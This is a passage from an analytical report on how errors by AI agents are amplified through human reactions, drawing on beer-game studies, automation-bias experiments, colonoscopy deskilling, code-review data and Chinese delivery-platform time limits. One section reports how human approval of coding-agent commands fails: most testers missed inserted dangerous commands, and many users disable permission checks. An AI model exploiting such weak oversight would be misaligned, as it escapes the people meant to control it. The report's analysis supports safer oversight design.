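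Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 with reliable records, which had 44 players. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so an increase of 4 cases had become an increase of 28. The peak came around week 20, long after the change that caused it. Then the beer arrived, stocks piled up and orders collapsed. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. The true optimum was too complex to calculate, so the players may have been even further from it.

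Sterman describes the sevenfold increase as a rough measure of "closed-loop gain", the change in output divided by the change in input. This gain is closer to the multiplier in this report than to g, and an analyst who entered 7 as g would predict endless growth. The sevenfold figure also measures a temporary peak, whereas u/(1 − g) gives the level at which an error settles.

This happened mainly because players neglected the beer they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet. On average, players took account of only about a third of the beer on its way to them.

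One factory player ignored the stock already on order and ordered two-thirds of the shortfall every week. Nothing arrived for three weeks, so this player ordered about twice what was needed. Factory orders rose from 4 cases to 50, although the distributor's had risen only to 20. A factory player on another team counted everything on order and corrected about a third of the gap each week. That team's distributor placed larger orders, of up to 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by only 85% as much. People in the same job can therefore differ in whether they amplify or damp an error, so an analyst shouldn't assume that one person's measured reaction applies to another.

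Better information about customer demand doesn't stop orders from swinging more widely further up the supply chain. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes of this effect, but it still occurred.

After Sterman's games, most players blamed the customers. When asked to draw customer demand, they drew a large rise and fall, and some refused to believe the real figures. London's ambulance managers made a similar mistake when they blamed the extra calls on high demand. The people involved may report an outside cause that never existed, so an analyst should check the order or call records first.

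### Language models in the beer game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). They found that their best set-up cut costs by up to 80% compared with teams of students, but results varied widely between identical games. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 games and reached 8,644 in the worst one.

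Long and colleagues compared three models in this way. With the steadiest, Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders hardly differed between games, but the distributor's and factory's orders differed a lot, and the differences grew over the weeks. Taking a majority vote among 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help. They concluded that the agents lacked a stable ordering policy, so more samples mostly repeated the same faulty reasoning. One good test run is therefore weak evidence that a chain of agents won't amplify an error.

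*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek and GPT models as the agents in a beer supply chain. The variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain. Like people, the agents gave too little weight to beer already on order. Using a stronger model at a single stage above the retailer lowered that stage's costs but raised the chain's total costs, unless the agents could see each other's stocks.

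Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as steadier than people, a difference that comes mostly from a few human teams whose orders varied enormously. In one human study they use for comparison, the mean order variance was 8,434 but the median was only 20. For DeepSeek's weaker model, the mean was 39 and the median 19, so a typical chain of these agents did about as well as a typical human team. A simulation that uses language models in place of people might therefore reproduce ordinary swings in orders roughly correctly but miss the extreme ones.

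*AIM-Bench* (2025) also found significant ordering biases in most of the models it tested as inventory managers. In *Socratic Iterative Reasoning* (2025), Boussioux, Chen and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's swings with more carefully structured prompts. All the models named here are older than today's leading ones, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Agents filled every role in the two 2026 studies, so neither shows how a human distributor would react to an AI wholesaler's strange orders.

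### Getting a number for g

Logs are usually the easiest source for estimating r. In the phone example, r equals the share of all calls that are repeats, so when r is 0.20, 25 of the 125 calls are repeats. Suppose an analyst finds 150 repeats among 1,000 calls. The estimate is 0.15, with a 95% range of about 0.13 to 0.17 from chance alone. The total load could then be anywhere from 115 to just over 120 calls an hour, so the analyst can't tell whether the line is below its tipping point. With 10,000 calls and the same share of repeats, the range would shrink to between 0.143 and 0.157, which is below the tipping point. The real range is somewhat wider because calls on the same bad afternoon are not independent.

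The definition of a repeat call can affect the estimate more than chance does. Siddiqui and Perera counted anyone who called again within 24 hours, but could do this only for the half of the calls where the records identified the caller. This method misses people who call back from another phone or wait two days, and it includes people who call back with a new question. The analyst can repeat the calculation with a shorter and a longer window and report both results.

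Some people also call back after a correct answer. To find out how many calls the error adds, the analyst should compare repeat-call rates after wrong and right outputs in the same hour, so that both groups faced the same queue. If the rates are 0.30 and 0.08, the error adds 0.22 calls per wrong output. This is the size of the first round of reaction, and later rounds depend on g.

When people vary the strength of their reaction, as in the beer game, the analyst can fit a decision rule to each person's records. For each player, Sterman tested many combinations of settings for the rule and kept the one that came closest to the player's actual orders. On average, the fitted rules explained 71% of the variation in orders.

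Introducing the agent in stages gives better evidence of cause. The analyst uses the agent in some places or on some days and compares the total load with and without it. If the agent's errors directly cause 10 extra calls an hour and the total rises by 14, the multiplier is 1.4 and g is 1 − 10/14, or 0.29. If the rise could be anything from 11 to 17, g is between 0.09 and 0.41.

Comparing a random third of customers who get the agent with the rest misses part of the loop, because all the customers share one queue and the extra calls make everyone wait longer. Switching the agent on or off for whole days or whole sites avoids this. A trial with few customers will also tend to understate the gain at full scale, since g usually rises with exposure share.

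An organisation that changes everything at once loses this chance. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs and use an AI voice bot instead. According to Siddiqui and Perera, the staff union reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed its decision. Nobody can observe how many calls there would have been without the bot.

Before launch, the analyst may have no data and have to rely on judgement. Breaking g into parts that people can picture helps. An expert might say that one more call noticeably delays 5 to 10 other customers, and that 2% to 6% of them will call as a result. Multiplying the two low figures together, then the two high ones, gives a g of 0.1 to 0.6 and a multiplier of 1.1 to 2.5.

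Such estimates may get the direction right but the size badly wrong. When Siddiqui and Perera asked ten AI models to forecast the effects of a voice agent, all of them correctly predicted more repeat contacts. But they expected an increase of 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, while the increase in the simulator was 0.10. The simulator's figure rests on assumptions about voice agents, so the models wouldn't necessarily be five times too high at a real bank. Two of the weaker forecasters also gave 80% ranges that were much too narrow, often containing the simulated result only 11% to 50% of the time.

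Whatever the source of the estimate, the analyst should convert both ends of the range for g into multipliers. A g of 0.7, give or take 0.2, means a multiplier between 2 and 10, with a central estimate of 3.3. Writing this as "3.3, give or take 1.3" would leave out the worst cases, where the multiplier is between 4.6 and 10.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that g stays the same as the error grows. Climate scientists have disagreed about how far to trust this assumption. Roe and Baker used the formula to argue that warming is inherently hard to predict, because small uncertainties in the feedbacks become large ones in the result. *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* (2010) replied that the extreme sensitivity came from treating a curved relationship as a straight line. Their dispute is about climate, but an analyst studying phone lines who gets a g of 0.95 should still check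 whether g stays constant before reporting that the error grows twentyfold.

Thresholds are the most common problem when estimating g in workplaces. In the grocery shop, g is close to zero until the packers run out of spare time, then jumps. An average over quiet and busy evenings would not describe either, so the analyst should estimate g separately for each.

When g starts above 1, it can't stay there, because the shop has only sixty customers and most of them won't ring more than two or three times. In that case it is more useful to estimate how many people could react at most, how much staff time they could use up, and how quickly the error would reach those limits.

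People's reactions also change as they learn. Customers who have received several wrong delivery times may start to phone before their order is late, which raises g, or may ignore the messages altogether, which lowers it. Experience doesn't always help, since a beer game player who blames the customers has little reason to order differently next time. The agent may also change if its developers retrain it on what customers did. An estimate from the agent's first month may be wrong by its sixth, so the analyst should plan to measure g again.

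## Predicting how users and reviewers respond to an agent's mistakes

Loop gain depends on how people react to a mistake, and their reactions to the same mistake can vary widely. In the grocery shop, a packer who checks the delivery times might catch the ten-minute error or let it through. If the screen has shown warnings about correct times all week, the packer may ignore the next warning too. After a month of reading the agent's times, the packer may start making the same error, telling callers "twenty minutes" for a thirty-minute trip even when the agent is switched off.

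People tend to catch errors that they can see at a glance and correct easily, if they have time to look. They tend to accept errors when the output looks plausible, checking is tedious and the agent is usually right, which is the automation bias described earlier. They start to ignore a system after many warnings that turned out not to matter. When an agent consistently makes the same error and nobody tells people the right answer, they pick up the error themselves.

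### Learning an error from an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of twelve faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

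Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers, and it judged 65% of new sets to be more sad. The model scored 96% when they trained it on correct answers, so it could do the task well. But the human answers were right only 63% of the time, and a model that can't find a reliable pattern in its examples can gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer. To test this explanation, they made two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% "more sad". The model leaned towards "more sad" by the same 3 points when the other answers were correct, but answered "more sad" every time when they were random.

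Next, 50 new people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the model disagreed. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer for that set, also drifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of 50 sets to 61.4% in the last. By then they had picked up roughly three-quarters of the model's bias.

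For comparison, Glickman and Sharot replaced the model with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group, and participants who then saw their answers showed no drift. The researchers misled two further groups, telling one that the AI was a person and the other that the people were an AI.

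| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" in first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61.4% in the last block |
| AI | A person | 17% | 55.3% in the last block |
| People | AI | 32% | 54.6% in the last block |
| People | A person | 11% | 51.5% on average, with no drift |

The label largely determined whether people immediately deferred to the answers. The drift was largest when the answers were strongly biased and people believed they came from an AI.

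In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 after they worked with an algorithm that was always correct, and their estimates rose by about 2 points after they worked with one that guessed about 25 points too high. The two effects were equally strong by Glickman and Sharot's measures, but participants thought that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Staff who are surveyed about whether an agent has affected their judgement would therefore probably fail to report much of the harm.

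The paper describes a feedback loop, but in the faces experiment the bias passed only once from people to a model and then to other people. Nobody retrained the model on the last group's answers, so the experiment did not measure the loop gain. It also did not test whether the bias lasted.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what happens when people stop having an AI's help. Participants looked at images of tissue and diagnosed an imaginary disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images but was wrong about all ten images of one kind, in which 60% of the cells were light. In the first experiment, students with the AI misjudged 2.2 of these ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. The students with the AI rejected most of its bad advice but still made about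 three times as many mistakes on these images as the others.

In the second experiment, people misjudged 35% of these images with the AI and 18% after it was gone, compared with 5% for people who never had the AI. Those who had used the AI also tended to repeat its mistake on evenly balanced images, which it had never judged. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% after the AI was gone. Practicing alone first did not protect another group, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they had the AI. About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so people can know that an agent is unreliable and still follow it when it is wrong.

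Vicente and Matute write that biased advice can influence people in the long term, but their participants did the unaided task straight after the aided one. Participants in both teams' experiments also had no training in the task, had little at stake and never learned the right answers, whereas a packer hears from drivers and customers. On the other hand, the experiments exposed people to an AI for only one session, while staff may work with an agent for years. I expect the direction of these results to carry over to workplaces, but not their size. They probably carry over best to jobs with little feedback, such as screening job applicants, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

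People may also learn some errors more easily than others. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), Allan, Azcona and colleagues asked 782 people to choose words to describe strangers' characters based on their faces. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Suggestions that went against the stereotypes reversed people's usual bias, but this influence spread less well. An agent's error is therefore more worrying if it agrees with what staff already believe.

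### Warnings that people stop reading

The classic case of people ignoring warnings is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from the 1980s that did not use AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine gave several patients massive overdoses.

When the machine detected a less serious fault, it paused, and the operator could press "P" to proceed. It allowed this up to five times before requiring a full reset. Many of its messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual didn't explain. According to *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that most messages had nothing to do with patient safety. She had also understood from her training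 that an overdose was virtually impossible.

On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, a radiation therapy machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The display showed that the patient had received 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested. This looked like one of the usual harmless pauses, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The first attempt had already given the patient a massive overdose. Later simulations suggested a dose of between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, while the doctor had prescribed 180. The patient, who died five months later, was getting up to find help when the operator pressed the key, and felt a shock in his arm. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

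Pressing "P" had been the right response to earlier pauses, and nothing on the screen suggested that this one was different, so it would be unfair to blame carelessness. More vigilance training would probably have done little as long as harmless and lethal faults caused the same kind of pause.

The operator's experience had also helped trigger the fault, which occurred when someone edited the prescription very quickly, as people do after entering hundreds of them. The manufacturer's engineers couldn't reproduce it until the hospital's physicist told them to type faster. Students at another centre triggered the same bug on a related machine, the Therac-20, by editing in unusual ways. On that machine the bug only blew fuses, because separate protective circuits kept the beam off whether or not anyone was paying attention.

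Coding agents now create a similar situation when they ask for permission to run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not show fatigue, since most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, and it gives people an obvious chance to change the agent's direction. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

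A high approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands people miss, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the fall, but not why testers did not reject about five in six dangerous commands early in a session.

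Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. A threat model that lists human approval as a separate safeguard should include the number of errors that people catch and the other safeguards miss.

Anthropic published these results when it made the automatic checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Developers might also take more care than the testers, who had none of their own files at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session is probably a better guide to real work than the 13.6%, although testers who saw 50 requests may have differed from those who saw fewer.

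### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on an agent may also become worse at doing the job without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors performed with such a system turned off after they had begun using it.

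*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that counted only examinations without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they randomly decided which examinations would use it. Doctors therefore probably did not keep the easier patients for examinations without AI, but the comparison with the earlier months was not randomised.

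The computer scientist Venet Osmani suggested other possible causes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits. This affects the remedy, since changing a habit is probably quicker than relearning a skill.

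van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination, which is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

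In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that trials comparing AI with no AI will exaggerate the AI's benefit if doctors in the comparison group have become less careful because they use AI on other patients.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors used AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was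 not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the study measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without. Training may matter too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six doctors.

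Most workplaces with an agent resemble the Polish centres more than the Norwegian ones, because staff use the agent most days and work without it only during an outage or on an unusual case. A threat model should therefore include the plausible risk that staff become somewhat worse at working without the agent, and the organisation should measure this by having them do a sample of cases unaided.

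### More code with less review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the prediction that an organisation's work will get worse if its reviewers accept more errors and lose their skills. The study covered 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling its output with AI. The company measured output by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product.

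Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Meanwhile, human review declined. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get through review, so reviewers didn't simply trust the AI's code. The decline may therefore have been due more to workload than to automation bias.

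Other evidence suggests that review is becoming less thorough. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half since early 2024, including on changes with no trace of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

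The revert rate is only weak evidence of the number of errors. Before a revert happens, someone has to notice a defect, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than patch it. Suppose 4 in every 100 changes are defective and developers revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If defects rise to 6 in 100 but developers revert only a third of them, the rate is still 2%. Less thorough review could cause both the rise in defects and the drop in the share reverted.

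Reverts are better at revealing sudden breakages, because people notice when a product crashes, even if the code got little review. He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that reverts can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. A security hole might go unnoticed for years, and developers may fix errors without recording them.

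The company's other figures are less reassuring. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, and they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold, although their share did not grow. For a threat model, the study is good evidence that a company can double its code output for some months without obvious breakage, but it provides little evidence about errors that take longer to surface.

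### Questions for predicting the response

An analyst can ask these questions about each group of people who see the agent's output:

1. **Can they tell what the right answer is without the agent, and do they have time to?** If not, they will mostly accept its errors. The number of outputs each person checks in an hour is a good first measure.
2. **How many of the warnings they see need any action?** If very few do, people will probably learn to click through. The organisation can test this by slipping in a harmless fake error now and then and counting how many people catch it.
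3. **Does a serious warning look different from a trivial one, and does it require a different action?** If both need the same key, people will probably treat them alike.
4. **Do the errors go the same way each time?** In Glickman and Sharot's dots experiment, an algorithm with errors just as large but in random directions did not bias people's estimates. Consistent errors are the ones that people learn.
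5. **How soon do they find out that they were wrong?** Quick feedback helps people to catch errors and makes it harder to learn them.
6. **What happens to someone who overrules the agent?** Allan Tucker, another computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggested that doctors may find it less risky to agree with an AI than to defend a decision to overrule it.
7. **How often do they still do the job alone?** If the answer is almost never, the analyst shouldn't count on them as a backup during an outage.

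In the grocery shop, the packer has sixty arrival times to check on a busy evening and can't see when one is ten minutes too early. The errors all go the same way, and complaints reach the owner only the next morning. The packer will therefore probably accept the errors at first and may start to repeat them within weeks. If drivers reported their actual arrival times during the evening, the packer would be much more likely to catch the error after the first few deliveries.

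## Predicting how workers adapt to algorithmic targets

A packer who doubts a delivery time can ignore it. Workers are less free to ignore a target set by software when their pay depends on meeting it, so they are more likely to change how they work.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a supervisor's work, such as assigning tasks, setting deadlines, rating performance and deciding pay. On a food delivery platform, software picks a rider for each order and sets a time limit. A limit that is too short is the first-order error. Riders may then hurry, break traffic rules, refuse the job or try to trick the system, and the platform may treat whatever they do as evidence of how long the job takes.

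### The ratchet

When a time limit is slightly too tight, riders speed up to meet it. The platform then includes their faster times in the data it uses to set the next limit, creating a ratchet effect that makes the limit even tighter.

In an invented example, a platform allows 32 minutes for a trip that takes 28 minutes if the rider obeys the law. Riders want a margin in case the restaurant is slow or the lift is full, so they finish in 80% of the limit. The platform regularly resets the limit to the observed time plus 5 minutes.

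| Reset | Limit (minutes) | Riders' time | Time to spare for a lawful rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 32.0 | 25.6 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 30.6 | 24.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 29.5 | 23.6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 28.6 | 22.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 27.9 | 22.3 | −0.1 |
| Eventually | 25.0 | 20.0 | −3.0 |

The limit settles where L = 0.8L + 5, which gives 25 minutes. A rider who obeys the law is then three minutes late every time. The data never show that the limit has become unsafe, because the other riders deliver every order with a fifth of the time to spare, and the records would look much the same if a new shortcut had made the trip faster.

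The loop gain is 0.8, so a lasting mistake grows fivefold. If the platform adds 4 minutes instead of 5, the limit settles at 20 minutes instead of 25. A one-time mistake that shortens the limit fades, since each reset removes a fifth of what remains.

The result also depends heavily on how much of the time limit riders use. If they used 85% instead of 80%, the limit would rise to 33.3 minutes and they would finish in 28.3, which is lawful. An analyst who gets this share slightly wrong could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about safety. A platform that competes on speed might refuse to raise its limits, in which case they could only fall.

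Real riders can't speed up forever. If nobody could do this trip in under 22 minutes, the limit would stop falling at 27 minutes, with everyone riding as fast as they could. The limit could fall faster if riders who obey traffic laws lost pay for lateness and quit, because their slower times would disappear from the data.

### Meituan and Ele.me

The best-known case comes from China and predates today's AI agents. The platforms' software learned from past trips and set limits for millions of riders, so the same loop could arise if an AI agent did this job.

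In September 2020, the magazine Renwu (人物, 2020) published a six-month investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, the two dominant delivery platforms. Chuang (2020) published an English translation. A former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the maximum time allowed for a 3 km delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing remembered the shortest limit for 2 km falling from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019. These are individual memories, but the magazine also cites data showing that the industry's average delivery time fell by 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019.

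One rider in Shanghai told the magazine that he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders a day if he obeyed every traffic law. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had contacted nearly a hundred riders over four years, calls this rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm". Sun says riders who have long worked under the algorithm's control have no other way to meet its targets. This is a workaround like those of London's ambulance crews, but it can kill the rider or a passer-by.

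Sun considers shrinking time limits the most important cause of the growing number of accidents. According to Chuang, Shanghai's traffic police recorded about one rider killed or injured every two days in the first half of 2017, and Chengdu's police reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties in 2018. Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents in Shanghai in 2017, with 9 people killed and 134 injured, but these figures include parcel couriers.

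These figures show that the work is dangerous, but not that it was becoming more dangerous, because each covers one city in one period. The number of orders was also growing quickly, so accidents could have risen even if each trip was as safe as before. To link accidents to the limits, an analyst would need accidents per million orders before and after a limit changed.

### How strong each link is

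Sun also describes the ratchet in 人物, in a passage that the English translation leaves out. As riders work faster, Sun explains, they add more "short-duration data", which trains the algorithm to speed up again. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to discuss the system with the magazine, so this was an outsider's account.

The first link, from tight limits to rule-breaking, rests mostly on interviews, but riders, station managers and a traffic officer all gave similar accounts. The magazine's reporters also watched riders in Pudong, a district of Shanghai where police required them to wear numbered vests. Riders got 12 penalty points for riding without a vest, 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against the traffic. In the daytime more than 70% of riders wore the vest, though some of them still broke traffic rules. After dark, when the police had finished their shift, far fewer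 wore it. Riders evidently responded to enforcement and the size of the penalty, so it's plausible that penalties for lateness influenced them too.

The second link, from fast trips to the platform's data, is also fairly well supported. 虎嗅's *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, notes that the models are trained on the times of past orders. Some of those recorded times may be shorter than the actual ones. Chuang's translation describes riders who marked orders as delivered while still waiting for a lift, even though they risked a 500-yuan fine if the customer complained.

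The evidence is weakest for the last link, that these data led to shorter limits. The station manager remembered three separate notices from Meituan to speed up, which sounds more like company decisions than a model gradually shortening the limits on its own. Competition could explain such decisions. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes cutthroat competition between two companies that together controlled almost 98% of the market. A UCLA Anderson Review article on a study of meal deliveries in Hangzhou notes that customers can switch to a faster service if the promised time is too long.

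Some of the time saved may have come from better routes and having more riders nearby, rather than from faster riding. 黃 (2020), in *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, attributes the shorter limits mainly to software that optimised every stage of a delivery and partly to the growing number of riders. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatch let four riders do work that had needed five.

An analyst needs to separate these causes because they need different remedies. Removing unlawfully fast trips from the training data would stop a ratchet, but it wouldn't stop a manager from cutting limits to match a competitor. The analyst could stop updating the model in some districts and see whether limits there still fall. The analyst could also check how fast riders travel between the same two points, since better dispatch alone shouldn't change that.

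Customers also adapted to faster deliveries. One customer in Shanghai told the magazine that deliveries used to take about 45 minutes. Once they regularly took 26, the customer found waiting just over 30 minutes unbearable and called the rider five times. The apps made this worse by showing customers an earlier delivery time than riders had to meet. In one screenshot, the customer expected the food at 19:12, but the rider had until 19:45. Calls distract riders while they are on their scooters, and customers who are used to fast deliveries give platforms another reason to keep time limits short.

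### Whether more time makes riders slow down

Extending the limit, the obvious remedy, may not make riders slow down. After the platforms announced their first extensions in 2020, one comment quoted by Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site, predicted that riders would take more orders instead.

Some indirect evidence supports this. Some ride-hail drivers stop work once they have earned a set amount, which economists call income targeting. The University of Illinois reports that its researchers did not find this behaviour among crowdsourced delivery workers, who can carry several orders on one trip. Workers without an income target have more reason to use spare minutes to earn more.

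A regression discontinuity design can test the effect of extra time by comparing trips just above and below a cut-off. Suppose a platform adds five minutes to the limit for trips longer than 3 km. Trips of 2.9 and 3.1 km are otherwise almost alike, so if riders are clearly slower on the 3.1 km trips, the extra time is probably the reason. The analyst should also count how many orders each rider is carrying, because a rider can use the extra minutes from one order to deliver another.

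This method measures how riders respond to the current limit, which is an important weakness for studying a ratchet, because a ratchet works through later limits. The platform may set those limits months later, for trips on both sides of the cut-off.

### The remedies up to 2026

The day after the investigation appeared, Meituan responded by giving riders eight minutes of flexible time. Ele.me let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as passing the responsibility to customers.

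A single extension would not last in the invented example. Adding eight minutes to the final limit of 25 would raise it to 33, but riders would finish in 26.4 minutes and the next reset would lower the limit to 31.4. By the fifth reset it would be below 28 again. Nobody outside Meituan can tell whether the real eight minutes shrank too. But 新京报's *给红灯“停表”，为骑手“松绑”* (2026), a newspaper editorial, reports that in October 2025 the national traffic police still described riders' violations as fairly widespread and their accident rate as high. The extension was evidently not enough, though accidents might have been worse without it.

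In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" when assigning and assessing deliveries. That September, Meituan partly disclosed how it set delivery time limits. According to Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), one estimate used the typical length of each stage of a delivery and another relied mainly on distance. Meituan also promised extra time for bad weather, holiday surges and slow restaurants, and said it would show customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Sheehan and Du describe a later filing with the internet regulator in which Meituan stated that it displays the longest of four estimates.

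Choosing the longest of the four estimates prevents a ratchet only if at least one of them does not depend on how fast riders have been going. An estimate based on distance and a fixed speed would meet this condition. If all four used recent trip times, they could all shrink as riders sped up.

Red lights were a particular source of pressure. Meituan began adding an estimated time allowance for them in April 2022 (陆, 2026, *百万骑手将用上“等灯停表”，算法枷锁能否靠技术松绑？*), and in 2025 it set aside 100 million yuan to reward riders who didn't run them. But an average allowance can be wrong for a particular trip. 虎嗅 gives the example of a model that allows 40 seconds for a junction where the rider waits 100, so the rider has to make up the other 60.

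In summer 2026 the platforms started pausing delivery countdowns at red lights. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) explains that Meituan combines live signal data from traffic departments with the rider's location, direction and route. The app records how long the rider waits, then extends the time limit for that order. The pilot began in Suzhou in July. In August, Meituan, JD and Taobao Flash, the successor to Ele.me, announced the same change for Beijing.

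Meituan reported that the red-light pause added about two minutes to the average order in Suzhou, and that riders were running fewer red lights. The gain in Beijing was smaller. According to Meituan's figures in *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the pause had extended 4.24 million orders by an average of 45 seconds by 5 November. The pause did not yet work at every junction, and some riders had not turned it on because it requires Meituan's own navigation and they preferred another map.

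A less noticed change may do more to stop a ratchet. 刘 (2026), in *等红灯不计入外卖配送时长 北京部分区域9月试运行*, reported that the three platforms had agreed to assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when calculating delivery times for electric bikes. At that speed, 3 km takes 12 minutes, compared with four and a half minutes at 40 km/h, the typical top speed of the scooters in the 2020 investigation. A model trained on trips at the higher speed could learn to expect the shorter time, but under the cap, speeding riders can no longer shorten the time allowed for the ride itself. The time allowed for collecting the food and climbing the stairs could still shrink.

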